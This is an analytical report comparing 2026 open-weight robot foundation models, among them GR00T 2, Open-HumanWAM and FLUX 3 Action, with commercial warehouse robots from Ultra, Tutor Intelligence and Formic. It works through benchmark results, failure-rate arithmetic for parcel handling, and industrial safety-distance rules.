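Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) came out on 22 September, four weeks after Isaac. It describes an open-weight robot model with 7 billion parameters, built on a network already trained on video, images and audio. At release, the model had the highest success rate on the simulated tasks of RoboLab-120. It had less than half the parameters of the previous best open model and ran up to 3.95 times as fast. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 14 gigabytes, compared with 72 for Isaac, so they fit on a good gaming graphics card. Runway's *Praxis-1* is another open-weight model for robot control that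 builds on video pretraining.

Both are world-action models, as are GR00T 2 and Open-HumanWAM, the two other main releases of the autumn. All four learn to predict future video, whereas Isaac predicts percepts.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Licence | What it predicts besides movements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac 0.5 | 36 billion | 1 million hours of general video, 100,000 hours of robot experience | Apache 2.0 | Percepts |
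| GR00T 2 | Not found | 403,000 hours of egocentric video, 10,000 of UMI data, 23,500 of teleoperation | None announced by 18 November | Future images |
| Open-HumanWAM | Not found | 50,000 hours of egocentric video; one version adds robot recordings | Not found | Future images |

### GR00T 2: new tasks from a few demonstrations

Nvidia announced GR00T 2 on 9 November at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) explains that a single diffusion transformer predicts the upcoming images and the robot's movements together. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, the model has to predict both where the arm will go and what will happen once the part touches the slot.

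Nvidia's human video is all first-person, so it probably shows hands at work much more often than Isaac's general video does. The company has already published 100,000 hours of it. Nvidia also found that average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video grew.

GR00T 2's most useful results for a warehouse come from 50 tasks that the target robot had not done before. The model succeeded in 40% of trials with no demonstrations, 71% after fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, and 95% after five. Those five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and a light round of fine-tuning took about half an hour on one graphics card.

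Docca describes the result without demonstrations differently, saying that the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks (80%) at least once. The average success rate, which a warehouse would care about, could still be 40%, because a task counts as completed even if the robot failed at it most of the time.

The three minutes add one more task to a model already trained on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, so they aren't comparable with the 28 hours in Perceptron's scaling law.

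GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations by a person or a different robot. In one chemistry test, a robot learned to line a funnel with filter paper and wet it using only human demonstrations of the task, and succeeded 65% of the time. A YAM robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of trials after learning from demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. The robots first needed general recordings of their own movements, so Nvidia still relies on teleoperation.

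For long jobs, Nvidia adds a reasoning model that plans the steps and checks progress while GR00T 2 does the grasping and inserting. If a part falls, the reasoning model can call on other tools to recover and continue. The robot tried to assemble three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. Most of the failures were recoverable, since it succeeded 97 or 98 times per toy with the reasoning model, compared with 71 to 84 when GR00T 2 worked alone.

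A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on the Jetson Thor computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction.

Nvidia planned to release GR00T 2's weights, code and adaptation tools in December. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the company had not announced a licence by 18 November. Nvidia again called the model open in a press release on 1 December. Until Nvidia announces a licence, companies can't be sure they may use GR00T 2 commercially, whereas Isaac's terms are clear.

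Several companies are testing the model anyway. Docca lists Foxconn for building servers, Nexuni for handling laundry, and Siemens for various industrial uses, but gives no results. 易 points out that GR00T 2's scores come mainly from Nvidia's own experiments and that the model has not yet been shown to run stably for long periods in complex industrial settings.

### Open-HumanWAM: the data as well as the weights

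*Open-HumanWAM*, from Nvidia, Peking University and three other universities, comes with nearly everything another laboratory needs to repeat the work, including the 50,000 hours of egocentric video, the code that filtered it, the pretraining code, the trained models and the simulated tests. Nobody outside Perceptron can repeat the company's work on Isaac.

Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours of footage from five collections and discarded more than half. They dropped footage where the hands were out of view or the estimated hand positions jumped around, and trimmed stretches where nobody was doing anything. More than 80% of what remained came from internet video. It is divided into 35.9 million clips averaging about five seconds each, so it mostly shows short movements rather than whole jobs.

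The collections described hand movements in different ways, so the researchers converted them all to one format that also fits a two-armed robot. Each hand gets eight numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far open it is. They calculate the last number from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

and limit it to between 0 and 1. If a closed hand measures 2 centimetres and an open one 10, then fingertips 4 centimetres apart give g = 0.25, and a robot gripper can open by the same fraction. This lets the model learn movements directly from human video. Perceptron mentions no such hand positions for Isaac's general video. On the other hand, the format leaves out walking and driving, so it suits an arm beside a conveyor better than a robot that moves around a warehouse.

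HumanWAM-Vanilla, the version pretrained only on human video, completed 14.17% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks after fine-tuning on robot data, close to the 14.88% completed by the best policy on the August leaderboard. The gain from human video was much larger on real robots. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and the lighting, average success on four tasks was 67.5%, compared with 2.5% for a model without the human video. Warehouses change in similar ways as the daylight shifts and staff rearrange the shelves.

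The other version, HumanWAM-Goal, also learned from robot recordings and takes a picture of the desired result as part of its instructions, so a person can show it a photograph of a neatly packed box instead of describing one. It can adapt to a new goal picture without further training, but without fine-tuning it succeeded in 13.94% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0. Its 30.5% success rate on real robots is also far too low for paid work.

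### General-purpose models as competitors

Models with no special training for robots are also getting better at controlling them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the same day that Nvidia announced GR00T 2. 易 reports that in Anthropic's own tests the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, against 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Qin and colleagues had measured 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the two tests probably used different set-ups or scoring.

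In an Nvidia study from October, GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the RoboLab-120 tasks with the help of agent software, well above Praxis-1's 46.2%. But it took an average of 18.56 seconds to work out each action, and handling one parcel may take many actions. A general-purpose model like this is better suited to planning and checking, with a faster model moving the arm. Perceptron wants Isaac to do all of this in one network, so Isaac will lose part of its advantage if general-purpose models take over the planning.

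### Robots already at work

Ultra, Tutor Intelligence and Formic all sell the work of robots in warehouses or factories. Searches found no success rate per item for any of the three, and no count of how often people have to step in, although these would be the best numbers for judging a robot.

Ultra's packing robot, the OP1 Operator, comes closest to the parcel job. Deutscher (2026), in *Warehouse robot maker Ultra Robotics bags $62M*, compares it to a humanoid on the end of a traditional robot arm. It has two grippers shaped like the prongs of a forklift and reaches up to 10 feet. It sorts mixed deliveries into bins, collects the items for an order, puts them into an envelope or plastic bag, seals it and adds the shipping label. It can also pick up items it drops.

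The robot has wheels but no motor to drive them. Workers push it into place, lock the wheels and plug it into an ordinary wall socket and the local network. A plugged-in robot like this could more easily use a model as large as Isaac.

Ultra says the robot is ready within a few hours and handles up to 1,000 items a day. Deutscher doesn't say how many hours a day the robot works, but 1,000 items would mean one every 29 seconds over an eight-hour shift, or one every 86 seconds over 24 hours.

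*Tutor Intelligence launches second-generation intelligent warehouse robotics* (Dotson, 2026) describes how the company divides the work between two robots. Cassie, a single large arm on a wheeled box, can lift 50 pounds, pull thousands of pounds, and move between pallets. Sonny has two arms and moves small objects between bins on shelves. The company introduced Sonny alongside Ti0, a vision-language-action model with 4.5 billion parameters, an eighth of Isaac's total.

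Tutor also built a site where 100 Sonny robots produce training data. If every robot recorded for eight hours a day, the site would match Isaac's 100,000 hours in 125 days. The actual output is probably much lower, since AgiBot World also used 100 robots and collected only 2,976 hours. But Tutor records its data on the same robot it sells, so the joints, cameras and commands match, whereas Isaac's data may not include the robot arm a customer uses.

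Formic rents out robots for a monthly fee that covers the machine, software, maintenance and financing. *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company runs hundreds of robots in more than 100 American facilities, where they stack pallets, pack cases, load machines and assemble kits. Formic reports more than 750,000 hours of production, 99.6% uptime and a 97% renewal rate, but Dina's outlet has not verified these figures.

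Each of Formic's current robots does a specific job, so this record is weak evidence about general models, though it does show what they have to compete with. Formic's next step is to adapt Physical Intelligence's models to factory work using its own production data. Its launch video shows a humanoid packing bags into a box beside one of the older pallet-stacking robots.

### A capable robot and a productive one

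Formic's chief executive, Saman Farid, calls building a capable robot and making it productive in a factory "two very different challenges". To be productive, a robot that can do the job must also work quickly enough, for long enough and with little enough help to save the customer money.

Failures make the difference clear. Suppose the parcel robot takes 30 seconds per parcel, which is close to Ultra's number for an eight-hour day. Each time it fails, it waits two minutes while a worker deals with the parcel and restarts it. If f is the share of parcels that go wrong, the average time per parcel is

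30 + 120f seconds

The table applies this to an eight-hour shift and counts the parcels that the worker finishes.

| Success rate | Parcels handled | Times a worker has to help | Worker's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71% | 444 | 129 | 4 hours 18 minutes |
| 95% | 800 | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 98% | 889 | 18 | 36 minutes |
| 99.9% | 956 | 1 | 2 minutes |

GR00T 2 reached 71% with one demonstration and 95% with five. That 95% is an excellent result for a paper, but at that rate a robot in this warehouse would stand still for a sixth of the shift, an uptime of 83%, and one worker could look after six robots at most. To match Formic's 99.6% uptime, the robot could fail only about once in 1,000 parcels, if Formic counts every short stop as downtime. Formic may count only breakdowns, which would make the target easier.

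**Recovery from errors** can therefore help more than a better grip. If the robot notices a dropped parcel and picks it up in ten seconds, it saves the other 110 seconds and the worker's trip. Perceptron's percepts cover grasps and task stages, so Isaac could in principle detect a drop and try again, but the model card gives no recovery rate.

**Cycle time** depends only partly on the model. If real-time chunking saves 200 milliseconds per second of movement, a job with 20 seconds of movement gets four seconds shorter. Isaac's model card doesn't give a speed for any task. Imitation learning also copies the operators' timing, so a robot trained on cautious teleoperation will probably be slow.

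**Safety certification** is mostly separate from the quality of the model. Many countries base their rules for industrial robots on the standard ISO 10218, which covers the whole installation, including the gripper, barriers and emergency stops. A common rule sets the smallest safe distance between the arm and a sensor that detects people:

S = 1.6 × T + C

S is in metres, 1.6 metres a second is a walking speed, T is the time from detection until the arm stops, and C allows for someone reaching past the sensor. If T is 0.5 seconds and C is 0.2 metres, the sensor has to be a metre away.

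The stop must work even if the model freezes or loses its network connection, so engineers normally run it on separate, simpler hardware. They can also limit speed and force in the arm's controller, where fine-tuning the model can't change the limits. Isaac's model card covers none of this, which is normal for a model that doesn't come with a robot.

Perceptron offers the most in **integration**. Its LeRobot integration and policy server connect the model to the arm. The parcel robot would still need to get each parcel's destination from the warehouse's software, stop the conveyor when it falls behind, and report parcels it can't handle. Somebody also has to replace worn gripper pads and be on call when the line stops at night.

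Ryan Sanders of Mercato Partners, which led Formic's latest funding round, expects deploying, servicing and financing robots to become the bottleneck as they get smarter. Physical Intelligence has a partner, Formic, to do that work and supply data from real factories. Perceptron doesn't name a customer or an installation partner for Isaac 0.5 in its model card.
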